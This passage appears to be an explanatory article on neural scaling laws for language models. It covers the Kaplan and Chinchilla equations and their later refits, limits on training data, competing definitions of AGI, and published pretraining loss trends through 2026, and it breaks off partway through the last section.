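# Scaling laws, progress toward artificial general intelligence, and the demand for compute and memory

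## The terms, and the argument from scaling laws to AGI

In machine learning, a scaling law is a fitted equation that relates a model's performance to its size, the amount of data it learned from, or the computation used to train it. The best-known scaling laws concern large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), a paper from OpenAI and Johns Hopkins University, found that models predicted text better when they were larger and trained on more text with more computation, and that a simple equation could forecast the improvement. Companies and forecasters have since used such equations to estimate when artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive and to justify very large spending on chips, memory and data centres.

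The argument from an equation about predicting text to a case for building data centres has several steps, which rely on a few technical terms.

### Tokens, parameters and training

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which can be common words, fragments of rarer words, or punctuation marks. Kaplan and colleagues used a vocabulary of 50,257 possible tokens. Their collection of web pages held about 16.2 billion words, which came to 22.9 billion tokens, or roughly 1.4 tokens per word. D stands for the number of tokens in the training data.

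The model is a very large mathematical function, nearly always of a design called the transformer. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers in that function, and N is the number of parameters. The models in the 2020 paper had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters.

Pretraining is the first stage of training. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes how it works. The developer starts with random parameters and a passage of text. At each position, the model uses only the preceding tokens to assign every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program compares these probabilities with the actual next token, computes an error score, and works backwards through the model to find how to adjust each parameter slightly so that the passage becomes more probable. It repeats this over the whole body of text. The developer hopes that the regularities the model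 learns will also help it predict text it was not trained on.

Reinforcement learning (RL) comes later. The model attempts problems or tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. According to Raschka (2026) in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, pretraining gives a model its knowledge and the later stages help it access that knowledge. The "harness", the software around the model that supplies tools and instructions, then lets it use the knowledge.

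Inference, which means running a trained model, also takes computation, and a developer can choose to use more of it on each answer. The lecture notes *Scaling Laws* describe models that "think longer" before responding, and a cruder method in which the model generates many independent solutions to the same problem.

### Loss and perplexity

The error score in pretraining is called the loss. Raschka explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". When the model is given "I really like", the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigns to "chocolate". Perplexity expresses the same information as e raised to the power of the loss.

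| Probability given to "chocolate" | Loss | Loss in bits (base-2 logarithm) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 1.39 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 6.64 | 100 |

A perplexity of 4 means that the model's uncertainty was the same as in a choice among four equally likely tokens. Each halving of the token's probability adds 0.69 to the loss, or exactly one bit. Greene points out that the loss in bits is the least storage a program would need to record the token if it could use the model's predictions. This is why some researchers describe pretraining as compression.

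A published loss is an average over many tokens. If a model gives one correct token a probability of 0.5 and the next 0.25, its average loss is 1.04 and its perplexity is 2.83. Some charts label the loss "log-perplexity", which is the same quantity. Comparisons need some care because the numbers depend on the test text and on how the software splits it into tokens.

No model can bring the loss to zero on ordinary text, because people finish a phrase like "I really like" in many different ways. Even a perfect predictor could only give each possible continuation the right probability. Researchers call the loss that remains the irreducible loss.

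### Counting computation

Training compute, C, is a count of floating-point operations (FLOP), each of them a single addition or multiplication. Kaplan and colleagues estimated it from the structure of the transformer. To process one token, the model multiplies each parameter by some number and adds the result to a running total. That makes two operations per parameter, or 2N. The backward pass, which finds the adjustments, costs about twice as much, because the computer has to work out how the error depends on the parameters and also how it depends on the intermediate results that pass from layer to layer. That adds 4N. The total is 6N for each token, and over D tokens:

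$$C \approx 6ND$$

One pass of the 1.5-billion-parameter model over the 22.9 billion tokens would therefore take about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A machine doing a thousand trillion operations a second would finish in just under two and a half days. The formula omits the computation needed to compare tokens with one another across the context, which is the text the model processes at once. Kaplan and colleagues judged this a small fraction of the total unless the context is long relative to the width of the model, so the estimate is less accurate for very long documents.

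With a fixed compute budget, a developer who doubles the parameters must halve the training tokens. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) uses the term "compute-optimal" for the split that gives the lowest loss. Using a trained model requires only the forward pass, about 2N operations per token for a model with N parameters, so an answer with ten thousand tokens of reasoning takes roughly a hundred times as much compute as an answer of a hundred tokens.

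### Power laws

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic form of a scaling law as

$$L(C) = L_{\infty} + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where L is the loss, L∞ is the floor that it approaches, and A and α are positive constants that researchers fit to the results of training runs. (N or D can take the place of C.) Subtract the floor, take logarithms of both sides, and the equation becomes a straight line with slope −α. So if a chart has axes on which each step multiplies by ten, instead of adding a fixed amount, a power law shows up as a straight line sloping down.

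The exponent α matters most, and it is small for language models. Kaplan and colleagues fitted a value of about 0.05 for compute. With that exponent, ten times the compute lowers the reducible part of the loss by about 11%, and halving that part takes a millionfold increase in compute.

Under the power law, multiplying compute by a million halves the loss. If the decline were exponential, with each added unit of compute halving the loss, twenty added units would cut it about a millionfold.

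The two are easy to confuse because compute has grown roughly exponentially. When compute multiplies by the same factor every year, a power law in compute becomes a steady percentage fall per year, and a chart with dates on the horizontal axis looks like smooth progress at a constant pace. The chart doesn't show that each step takes more compute than the last. Raschka praised a chart of this kind that OpenAI released in November 2026, but wished for a version with training FLOP on the horizontal axis.

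A fitted line also may not hold beyond the range of the data. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats scaling laws as local empirical models whose slopes can differ between regimes.

### What counts as AGI

The term AGI goes back to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud on military technology, and Shane Legg, later of Google DeepMind, independently coined it again in 2001. There is still no agreed test for AGI, and proposed definitions differ widely, as three examples show.

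OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". This definition is based on what the systems produce, and it is demanding because they must outperform people with little supervision.

*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper better known as "Levels of AGI", replaced a single threshold for AGI with a series of levels. A "Competent" AGI performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most non-physical tasks. "Expert" requires the 90th percentile and "Virtuoso" the 99th, with "Superhuman" above that. A system's level depends on what it can do, whether or not anyone deploys it. Morris and colleagues put OpenAI's threshold near Virtuoso and thought that many other definitions fitted Competent best. They rated the leading chatbots of September 2023 as "Emerging", one level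 below Competent.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as matching the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It adapts tests that psychologists use on people and divides the score equally among ten areas, with 100% meaning AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. Both scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning and retain new information.

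The standard for AGI also depends on which people a system is compared with. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, which is a lower standard on many tasks than the skilled adults in the DeepMind ladder.

The date of AGI depends heavily on which of these definitions one uses. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observed that neither of them named a definition or a test. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (*Scientific American*, September 2026) reported that Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks the early language models already qualified, because they were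 general even where they were clumsy.

The compute needed for AGI also depends on the definition. By the standard of Agüera y Arcas, developers had already used enough by 2023. By the charter's standard they needed a good deal more, though nobody can estimate how much without first saying how loss relates to paid work. On one component of the test in *A Definition of AGI*, the score stayed at zero from GPT-4 to GPT-5, so those two results provide no trend for estimating the compute that component requires. Joscha Bach, another researcher Musser interviewed, would include efficiency in the definition. Bach thinks a truly intelligent system should learn from far less text than today's models and should not need vast computing power for simple questions. On that view, a model that reached the required ability by using ever more text and computing power would not fully meet the definition.

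Most definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) share the idea of AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work, which is roughly what the term means in the argument from scaling laws.

### The argument in steps

Its proponents rarely set the argument out in full. Spelled out, it runs as follows.

1. Loss falls predictably as training compute grows.
2. Lower loss brings greater ability.
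3. This continues as far as AGI.
4. Gains in efficiency do not remove the need for more compute.
5. More compute means more chips and more memory.
6. So reaching AGI requires ever larger infrastructure, and that infrastructure is worth its price.

The evidence for (1) is empirical. Kaplan and colleagues found trends that held across more than seven orders of magnitude, with no sign of bending at the upper end, although they noted that the trends must flatten eventually.

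An example gives the intuition for the link from loss to ability (2). To give a high probability to the right number after "17 × 24 =", a model must either have memorised the answer or do something equivalent to multiplying. Text contains a great many kinds of such cases, and a predictor that keeps improving has to pick up more and more of what produced them. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, makes a strong version of the claim in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He holds that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. Raschka is more guarded, noting that loss does not measure success at tasks, but he finds it striking how well loss still tracks people's experience of using the models.

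The step to AGI (3) is an extrapolation. If ability keeps rising with compute, and human ability is a fixed level with no special status, then some finite amount of compute is enough to match it. Proponents can also count RL and longer reasoning at inference as ways of turning compute into ability, so the argument doesn't depend on pretraining alone.

Better algorithms let developers reach the same loss with fewer operations. Researchers track these gains through "effective compute", the training compute multiplied by the improvement in efficiency since some reference year. According to (4), better algorithms do not undercut the case for building, because the two factors multiply. A developer who learns to train twice as efficiently can use the same amount of compute to get a better model, and a competitor with ten times the chips can use the same method.

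The hardware premise (5) follows almost from arithmetic. A chip performs a limited number of operations per second, so doing more operations in the same time takes more chips or faster ones. The chips also need memory because they must continually fetch the model's parameters, which are stored in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor. A model in use also fills memory with its KV cache, the intermediate results for every token in its context. The cache grows with longer contexts and more simultaneous users.

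The conclusion (6) includes a claim about value that the five premises do not support. Its defenders have to add that AGI, or the systems built on the way to it, will earn or save more than the machinery costs. The definition in OpenAI's charter makes that easy to add, because it refers to economically valuable work. But Hendrycks and colleagues say their definition concerns "human-level AI, not economy-level AI" and does not directly predict automation. Someone who used their score to argue that AGI is near, and OpenAI's definition to argue that it will be profitable, would be using "AGI" in two different senses.

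## What the scaling laws for pretraining say

In 2017, Joel Hestness and colleagues showed that the error of neural networks falls as a power law in the amount of training data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) describes this work and a 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues as the foundation of the field. Most people who mention scaling laws mean the equations in the Kaplan paper.

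### The 2020 equations

Kaplan and colleagues varied both the size of their models and the amount of training text, which ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They found a separate power law for each resource, which held as long as the other two were plentiful:

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076} \qquad L(D) = \left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{0.095} \qquad L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

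The constants N_c, D_c and C_c set the height of each line. They depend on how the software splits text into tokens and have no deeper meaning. The exponents set the slopes. If the exponent is α, ten times as much of a resource multiplies the loss by 10^(−α), and halving the loss takes 2^(1/α) times as much of the resource. For compute, that is 2^20, or about a million times as much.

| Resource | Exponent | Fall in loss from ten times as much | Increase needed to halve the loss |
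|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 16% | about 9,000 times |
| Data | 0.095 | 20% | about 1,500 times |
| Compute, well allocated | 0.050 | 11% | about 1,000,000 times |

These equations have no floor, so the percentages apply to the whole loss.

Two other findings made the result look general. The shape of the model hardly mattered. A wide model with 6 layers came within 3% of the loss of a narrower one with 48. On books and Wikipedia, which differed from the training text, the models' loss was somewhat higher but fell in parallel with their loss on text like the training data. If design changes the loss by a few percent and scale cuts it by half, a laboratory gains more by spending its money on scale.

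### Predictable and steeply diminishing

In *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that the laws prove "poor but predictable scaling". He points out that the charts look like steady progress because both axes are logarithmic. On the compute chart, the loss falls from 6 to 3 while compute rises a millionfold. If one defines accuracy as the reciprocal of loss, the compute required grows as the twentieth power of accuracy, the parameters as the thirteenth and the data as the eleventh. Problems that computer scientists consider tractable rarely involve a power above three.

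In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Ord said that the field has already achieved one halving, that a second would take another millionfold increase in compute, and that a third is probably out of reach.

Ord accepts that scaling worked. GPT-3 used about 70 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3, and each model was clearly better than the one before. With the 2020 exponent, a 70-fold increase in compute lowers the loss by about a fifth. Ord thinks people inside the laboratories were enthusiastic because they had started with small budgets, a large company could afford to spend thousands of times more, and the benefits might grow much faster than the loss fell.

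"Diminishing returns" can therefore mean two different things. In the ordinary sense, every power law with a small exponent has them from the start. The writer Gwern, in *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'*, would reserve the phrase for a model that does worse than the known law predicts. A report that a new model "showed diminishing returns" is news only if the model fell short of that prediction.

### Chinchilla

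The 2020 paper also recommended how to divide a compute budget between a larger model and more text, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and tokens as C^0.27. With a hundred times the compute, a developer would build a model about 29 times larger and train it on only 3.5 times as much text. Developers broadly followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion, and all three were trained on roughly 300 billion tokens.

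In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind concluded that these models were far too large for their data. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and used three methods to estimate the best split of compute between model size and training data.

1. They trained each size of model for four different lengths of time, then looked up which run had the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute. The best model size grew as C^0.50.
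2. They fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each. Plotted against size, the loss forms a valley: small models lack capacity and large ones run out of budget before they have processed enough text. The bottom of the valley moved as C^0.49.
3. They fitted one equation to all the final losses, which gave C^0.46.

All three methods imply that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. The rule of thumb that came out of the paper is 20 tokens per parameter. The equation from the third method is now the standard form of a scaling law:

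$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect predictor would have. The second term, A/N^α, is the penalty for having only N parameters, and the third, B/D^β, is the penalty for training on only D tokens.

The best split follows from the equation with little algebra. Compute is about 6ND, so on a fixed budget 1% more parameters means about 1% fewer tokens. The extra parameters shrink the second term by α percent of itself, and the missing tokens raise the third term by β percent of itself. At the best split these two changes cancel:

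$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}$$

This condition implies that the best N grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and the best D as C^(α/(α+β)). When α and β are about equal, both exponents are about one half.

To test the prediction, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla on Gopher's compute budget, with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. The fitted equation gives these losses for the two models, and for a third with a hundred times Chinchilla's compute:

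| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Parameter term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| 100 times Chinchilla's compute | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |

Gopher was trained on too little text for its size. This shortage caused nearly all of its avoidable loss, so its developers could have used fewer parameters with little increase in loss.

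Chinchilla clearly outperformed Gopher in practice. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%, and did better in 51 of the subjects and worse in four. On BIG-bench, another set of tasks, it averaged 65.1% against 54.4%. Chinchilla was also smaller, so it took less compute to run. But the comparison tests the law on only one pair of models at one scale, as Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledged. The models also differed in other ways. For example, Chinchilla was trained with a newer version of the training algorithm, and the paper's appendix shows that this helped.

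In the last row of the table, a hundred times the compute lowers the loss from 1.94 to 1.81, a fall of 6%. The 2020 exponent would have given a fall of 21%, to about 1.54, which is below Hoffmann's floor. So Ord is right that the newer law makes the returns look worse for the total loss. But only 0.25 of Chinchilla's 1.94 was above the floor and therefore avoidable, and the hundredfold increase removes half of that. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, by Tim Pearce and Jinyeop Song, gives the exponent for the loss above the floor as 0.155 with Hoffmann's constants and 0.178 with corrected ones. Halving the avoidable loss then takes 50 to 90 times the compute, whereas Ord's figure of a million times is for halving the total loss, most of which can't be reduced.

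Kaplan and colleagues had already suggested measuring the distance to the floor, using a thought experiment in which someone appends random tokens to every passage. The loss rises by a constant that no model can remove, and the percentage improvements all shrink, although the models are exactly as good as before. That seems a good reason to prefer the avoidable loss. Still, each halving of the avoidable loss takes 50 to 90 times as much compute, and it is unclear how useful a halving is in practice. The measure also depends on E, which nobody can observe directly.

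### Why the two papers disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the learning-rate schedule. The learning rate is the size of each adjustment to the parameters, and developers usually lower it towards the end of training. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for every run, so the shorter runs stopped before the rate had come down and performed worse than they would have with a schedule matched to their length.

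Two papers from 2024 found other causes. Pearce and Song traced most of the gap to how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters. The 2020 paper's N excluded the embedding table, which converts each token in the vocabulary into a list of numbers, because the trends looked cleaner without it. The table is a negligible share of a large model's parameters, but it is half the total in a model with about 10 million other parameters, and many of the 2020 models were around that size or smaller. Pearce and Song used Chinchilla's equation to simulate 20 models in the 2020 range of sizes. When they left out the embeddings, they recovered an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78, close to Kaplan's 0.73. They then trained five tiny models as a check, and the exponent was 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without the embeddings.

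Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, instead reproduced the 2020 result experimentally and corrected one thing at a time, over more than 900 training runs. These are their results on a dataset of web pages called RefinedWeb:

| Setup | Model size grows as C to the power |
|---|---|
| Reproduction of the 2020 method | 0.84 |
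| Counting the compute of the model's last layer | 0.71 |
| Shortening the warm-up | 0.60 |
| Matching the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.57 |
| Tuning the optimiser for each model size, with a constant learning rate | 0.50 |

(The reproduction starts higher than 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues first measured 0.88 and then adjusted it.)

During warm-up, the start of training, the learning rate rises from zero. In the 2020 setup, this lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model. The small models should have finished training by around then, so they needed extra text to get past the warm-up. This made them appear to need more data than they did, so the need for data seemed to grow slowly with compute. The learning-rate schedule, which Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected was the cause, made little difference, and the last setup reached their exponent without lowering the learning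 rate at all.

The two explanations overlap more than they compete. In both, the largest share of the discrepancy comes from compute or parameters that the 2020 paper did not count, and the problem lies in the smallest models. When Porian and colleagues reproduced the 2020 method, a straight line explained 99.9% of the variation in the best model size on RefinedWeb, but its slope was still far from right for larger models. A close fit within the range of the experiments is therefore weak evidence that the same slope holds beyond it.

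### What survived refitting

Chinchilla's equation also had a mistake. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), from the research group Epoch AI, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues noted that the third method disagreed with the other two. The published constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, but Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla on only 20. The reported range for the model-size exponent, 0.454 to 0.455, was also implausibly narrow, because that precision would have taken some 600,000 training runs.

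Epoch AI didn't have the original data, so it recovered 240 of the runs from a chart in the paper by reading the position and colour of each dot. Its fit to those points was

$$L(N,D) = 1.82 + \frac{482}{N^{0.348}} + \frac{2085}{D^{0.366}}$$

Hoffmann's team confirmed the cause. Their fitting program averaged the errors instead of adding them up, which made the values it was minimising so small that it stopped too early. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the published paper made the problem worse.

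With the new constants, Chinchilla almost meets the condition for the best split, as both sides come to about 0.028. With the old constants, the two sides are 0.028 and 0.046, which would mean that Chinchilla should have been trained on more text. The refit therefore restored support for the 20-to-1 rule and brought the three methods into agreement.

The new constants also change the forecast. They predict a loss of 1.97 for Chinchilla and 1.89 for a hundred times the compute, compared with 1.81 for that larger amount under the old constants. The floor moved up by 0.12, about as much as the improvement that the old equation predicted from the hundredfold increase. The individual constants are still uncertain. The one estimated at 2,085, for example, has a standard error of about 1,300. Anyone who uses the equation to estimate how far language models are from perfect prediction is relying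 on its least certain part.

The parameter counts that Hoffmann and colleagues listed differ by up to 15% from those implied by the architectures they described. Schaeffer and colleagues later refitted the law with three versions of the counts, and the best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter each time. They then distorted the counts on purpose. Multiplying them all by a constant changed the ratio but kept it steady across compute budgets. Adding a constant to them all, which is roughly what happens when someone includes or omits the embeddings, made the best ratio drift as compute grew. Because the analysis reuses the original runs, it shows that the conclusion is robust to bookkeeping errors but is weaker evidence about whether new experiments would agree. Besiroglu and colleagues note that other groups have found roughly proportional scaling with their own models. One of those groups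 found that cleaner text favours fewer tokens per parameter.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest training loss for a fixed training budget. The rule doesn't account for the compute needed to run the model afterward, which is lower for smaller models. Developers who expect to run a model billions of times therefore now often train a smaller one on well over 20 tokens per parameter.

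If every run in an experiment uses about 20 tokens per parameter, N and D always rise together, which makes it hard to separate their effects. Forecasts from the fitted equation can then be accurate for other runs at the same ratio but poor at different ratios. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) used models with other ratios to test equations fitted to compute-optimal runs. On average, Chinchilla's form explained 78% of the variation and Kaplan's explained 50%.

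Researchers are still improving the form of the scaling law. *Skaling* (2026) combines Chinchilla's exponents with the link between size and data in Kaplan's joint equation, where a shortage of one affects the value of the other. On one large set of runs, its error in extrapolating to larger models was about a third of Chinchilla's, but its advantage at the farthest extrapolations nearly disappeared when it was fitted to the full set.

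### When the text runs out

Growing parameters and tokens equally requires a great deal of text. By Hoffmann's first method, a compute-optimal model with a trillion parameters needs 21 trillion tokens, and one with ten trillion parameters needs 216 trillion. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) cited an estimate that such growth would exhaust high-quality English text by 2024. Pretraining continued past that year, but the limited supply of text is a real constraint, and for most other languages it was one from the start.

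The obvious remedy is to use the same text more than once. Muennighoff and colleagues trained over 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters, on repeated data. They replaced D in Chinchilla's equation with an "effective" amount of data:

$$D' = U + U R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)$$

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repetitions after the first pass, and R* is a constant estimated at about 15. Each repetition is worth a little less than the one before.

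| Passes over the same text | Worth, in multiples of the unique text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 10.5 |
| 40 | 14.9 |
| No limit | 16 |

For up to about four passes, repeated text is nearly as good as new text. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that made four passes over 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that made a single pass over 178 billion. After about 16 passes, further repetition quickly becomes less useful. However many times a text is repeated, it is never more useful than new text 16 times as long. Even unlimited repetition would cut the data term in Chinchilla's equation by only 54% with the original β, or 64% with the refitted one.

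Some models with many repetitions got worse during training, so results can fall short of the formula. They can also exceed it, as when mixing computer code into the training text roughly doubled the effective data, even for tests in ordinary language. The experiments also showed that when text is scarce, extra compute is better spent mostly on further passes through it and less on parameters. A model built that way had 27% fewer parameters than Chinchilla's rule recommended, and a lower loss.

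It is unclear how well the constant of 15 applies to the trillions of tokens that large models use. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) found, in a mathematical model and then in experiments, that larger datasets could be repeated more times before the gains ran out. One might expect the reverse, since an enormous collection already contains the same ideas many times in different words. The experiments trained language models for 100 passes over datasets of 0.2 to 2 billion tokens. The result is encouraging for developers with a lot of text, but they use several thousand times more than 2 billion tokens.

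The limit may also depend partly on the training method. Standard language models are autoregressive: they predict each token from the ones before it. A diffusion language model learns to fill in randomly hidden tokens, so its task changes with each pass over a document. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) compared the two using Muennighoff's framework and found that diffusion models gained more from repeated text. If that holds at scale, a shortage of text would increase the demand for compute, because models would be trained for more passes over the same text.

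These formulas all assume that additional training text will be as good as the text already used. A developer who has already used the best text will gain less from the rest than the formulas predict.

### Why power laws appear

Kaplan and colleagues admitted that they had no solid theory for any of their laws. They hoped for one that would explain them as statistical mechanics explained the gas laws, which people had used long before they could explain them. Researchers have since proposed several explanations.

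One of them, which Eric Michaud and colleagues developed, starts from rarity. Suppose that predicting text draws on a huge number of separate facts and skills, and that the k-th most common of them is useful with a frequency proportional to 1/k^(1+a), where a is a small positive number. Word frequencies follow a similar pattern. If a model learns the commonest first and has mastered n of them, its remaining error comes from all the rest:

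$$\sum_{k>n} \frac{1}{k^{1+a}} \approx \frac{1}{a\,n^{a}}$$

This is a power law in n. It also suggests why returns diminish, since each new skill is rarer than the last and takes more text to find.

Liu's *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* attributes part of a model's error to its width and part to its depth. A model has to represent many more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere with one another. Liu finds that this contributes an error proportional to 1/width. The layers mostly work by averaging out one another's errors, which leaves an error proportional to 1/depth. If developers widen and deepen a model in proportion, its parameter count N grows as the cube of its width, so both errors fall as N to the power −1/3. The fitted values of α, 0.34 and 0.35, are close to 1/3.

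The agreement is suggestive, but so far the theories have mostly accounted for exponents that researchers had already measured. Hoffmann and colleagues cited earlier theoretical results for simpler cases that point to about one half for both α and β, but their fitted values were well below that. Other theorists are trying to derive the data exponent from the statistics of text, for example from how quickly extra context makes the next token easier to predict. Such a method could in principle predict the slope for a new kind of data before anyone trains a model on it, which would be a much harder test than accounting for known exponents.

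### What the equations leave out

The variables in these equations are parameters, tokens, operations and loss, with no measure of ability. Kaplan and colleagues said it would be important to find out whether lower loss leads to better performance on real tasks, and warned that a smooth curve might hide abrupt changes in what models can do.

The scaling laws have no terms for memory, money or calendar date, although a model with more parameters needs more memory. C counts arithmetic operations, whatever chip performs them and at whatever price. Lu (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, calls this "logical compute" and argues that the laws have carried over from one generation of hardware and methods to the next because of this abstraction. The abstraction also means that a company can't predict the cost of its next model from the exponent alone, since the cost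 also depends on how many operations the company gets for its money. Similarly, a forecast for 2030 needs a separate assumption about how fast compute will grow.

The equations also don't guarantee that the line continues. The 2020 paper estimated where its line would have to break. Beyond a certain point, its compute law predicted a lower loss than its data law allowed for the amount of text it recommended. The two laws met at about a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and 10⁴ petaflop-days (roughly 9 × 10²³ operations), give or take a factor of about ten. Chinchilla used nearly that much compute two years later, and by Ord's figures GPT-4 used more than twenty times as much. By then developers had abandoned the 2020 recipe and were increasing the amount of text much faster than it recommended, so they never reached that particular limit.

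Chinchilla's equation avoids the contradiction, but Hoffmann and colleagues saw a slight bend in their data. When they fitted separate lines to the small, medium and large training runs, the lines had different slopes, and the largest runs suggested that the best models for very large budgets might be smaller than the equation predicts. They left the bend out of the equation and wrote that they might still be overestimating the best size for large models.

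## Whether lower loss has meant greater ability

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their equation on a model with 70 billion parameters. Most leading models since then have probably been larger, but their developers rarely published the loss, so for several years outsiders could only guess whether loss was still falling. OpenAI and Anthropic released figures in November and December 2026. These figures help answer whether loss kept falling in the largest models and whether the models became more capable when it did, two questions that people often merge.

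### GPT-4 and the "wall"

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) still contains the best public test of a scaling law at full size. The company trained a series of smaller models in the same way as GPT-4, each using at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. It measured their losses on its own code, which it had kept out of the training data, and fitted a power law with a floor to the results. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, the company used this fit to forecast the model's final loss, without using any results from that run. The final loss almost exactly matched the forecast.

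The GPT-4 Technical Report did not disclose the model's size, data or compute, so nobody outside OpenAI could compare the slope of its scaling law with Chinchilla's. But a developer deciding whether to pay for a large training run mainly needs the law to hold for its own training recipe, and it held for OpenAI's.

Doubts became public in November 2024. *The Information* reported in *OpenAI Shifts Strategy as Rate of 'GPT' AI Improvements Slows* that some employees who had tried Orion, OpenAI's next large model, saw a smaller improvement than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start another company, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Commentators began to speak of a "wall", and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on social media that there was none. In a lecture that December, Sutskever said that pretraining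 as people knew it would end because there is only one internet to train on.

These reports described people's impressions of the models and gave no loss figures. The scaling laws also implied a smaller jump. OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, and Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that each half-step in the version number had meant roughly ten times the pretraining compute. Under a power law, a tenfold increase should bring a little over half the gain of the 70-fold increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The reports were therefore evidence of a wall only if GPT-4.5 fell short of this smaller gain, and the public could not tell whether it had.

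GPT-4.5 was clearly better than GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time. In OpenAI's own tests, it scored 71.4% on GPQA, which consists of graduate-level science questions, against 53.6% for GPT-4o, and 36.7% against 9.3% on AIME, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians. But o3-mini, a small model that OpenAI had already trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, scored 79.7% on GPQA and 87.3% on AIME. GPT-4.5 also cost thirty times as much as GPT-4o per input token, and OpenAI withdrew it from its service for programmers within five months. The comparison with o3-mini shows only that another way of using compute had become better value for mathematics and science, but many people took these events as the end of scaling.

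### The loss curves of late 2026

In November 2026, Pachocki published the loss of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed set of the company's code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and below 0.8 for the best models of 2026. The typical probability (geometric mean) that the models assigned to the actual next token therefore rose from 37% to 40%, and then to more than 45%.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fits two connected straight lines to these points. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. A fall of 0.1 would take four and a half years at the earlier rate, but takes less than eight months at the later one. The ratio depends on how the lines are drawn. METR's range is four to ten times, according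 to a Swedish news report, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026).

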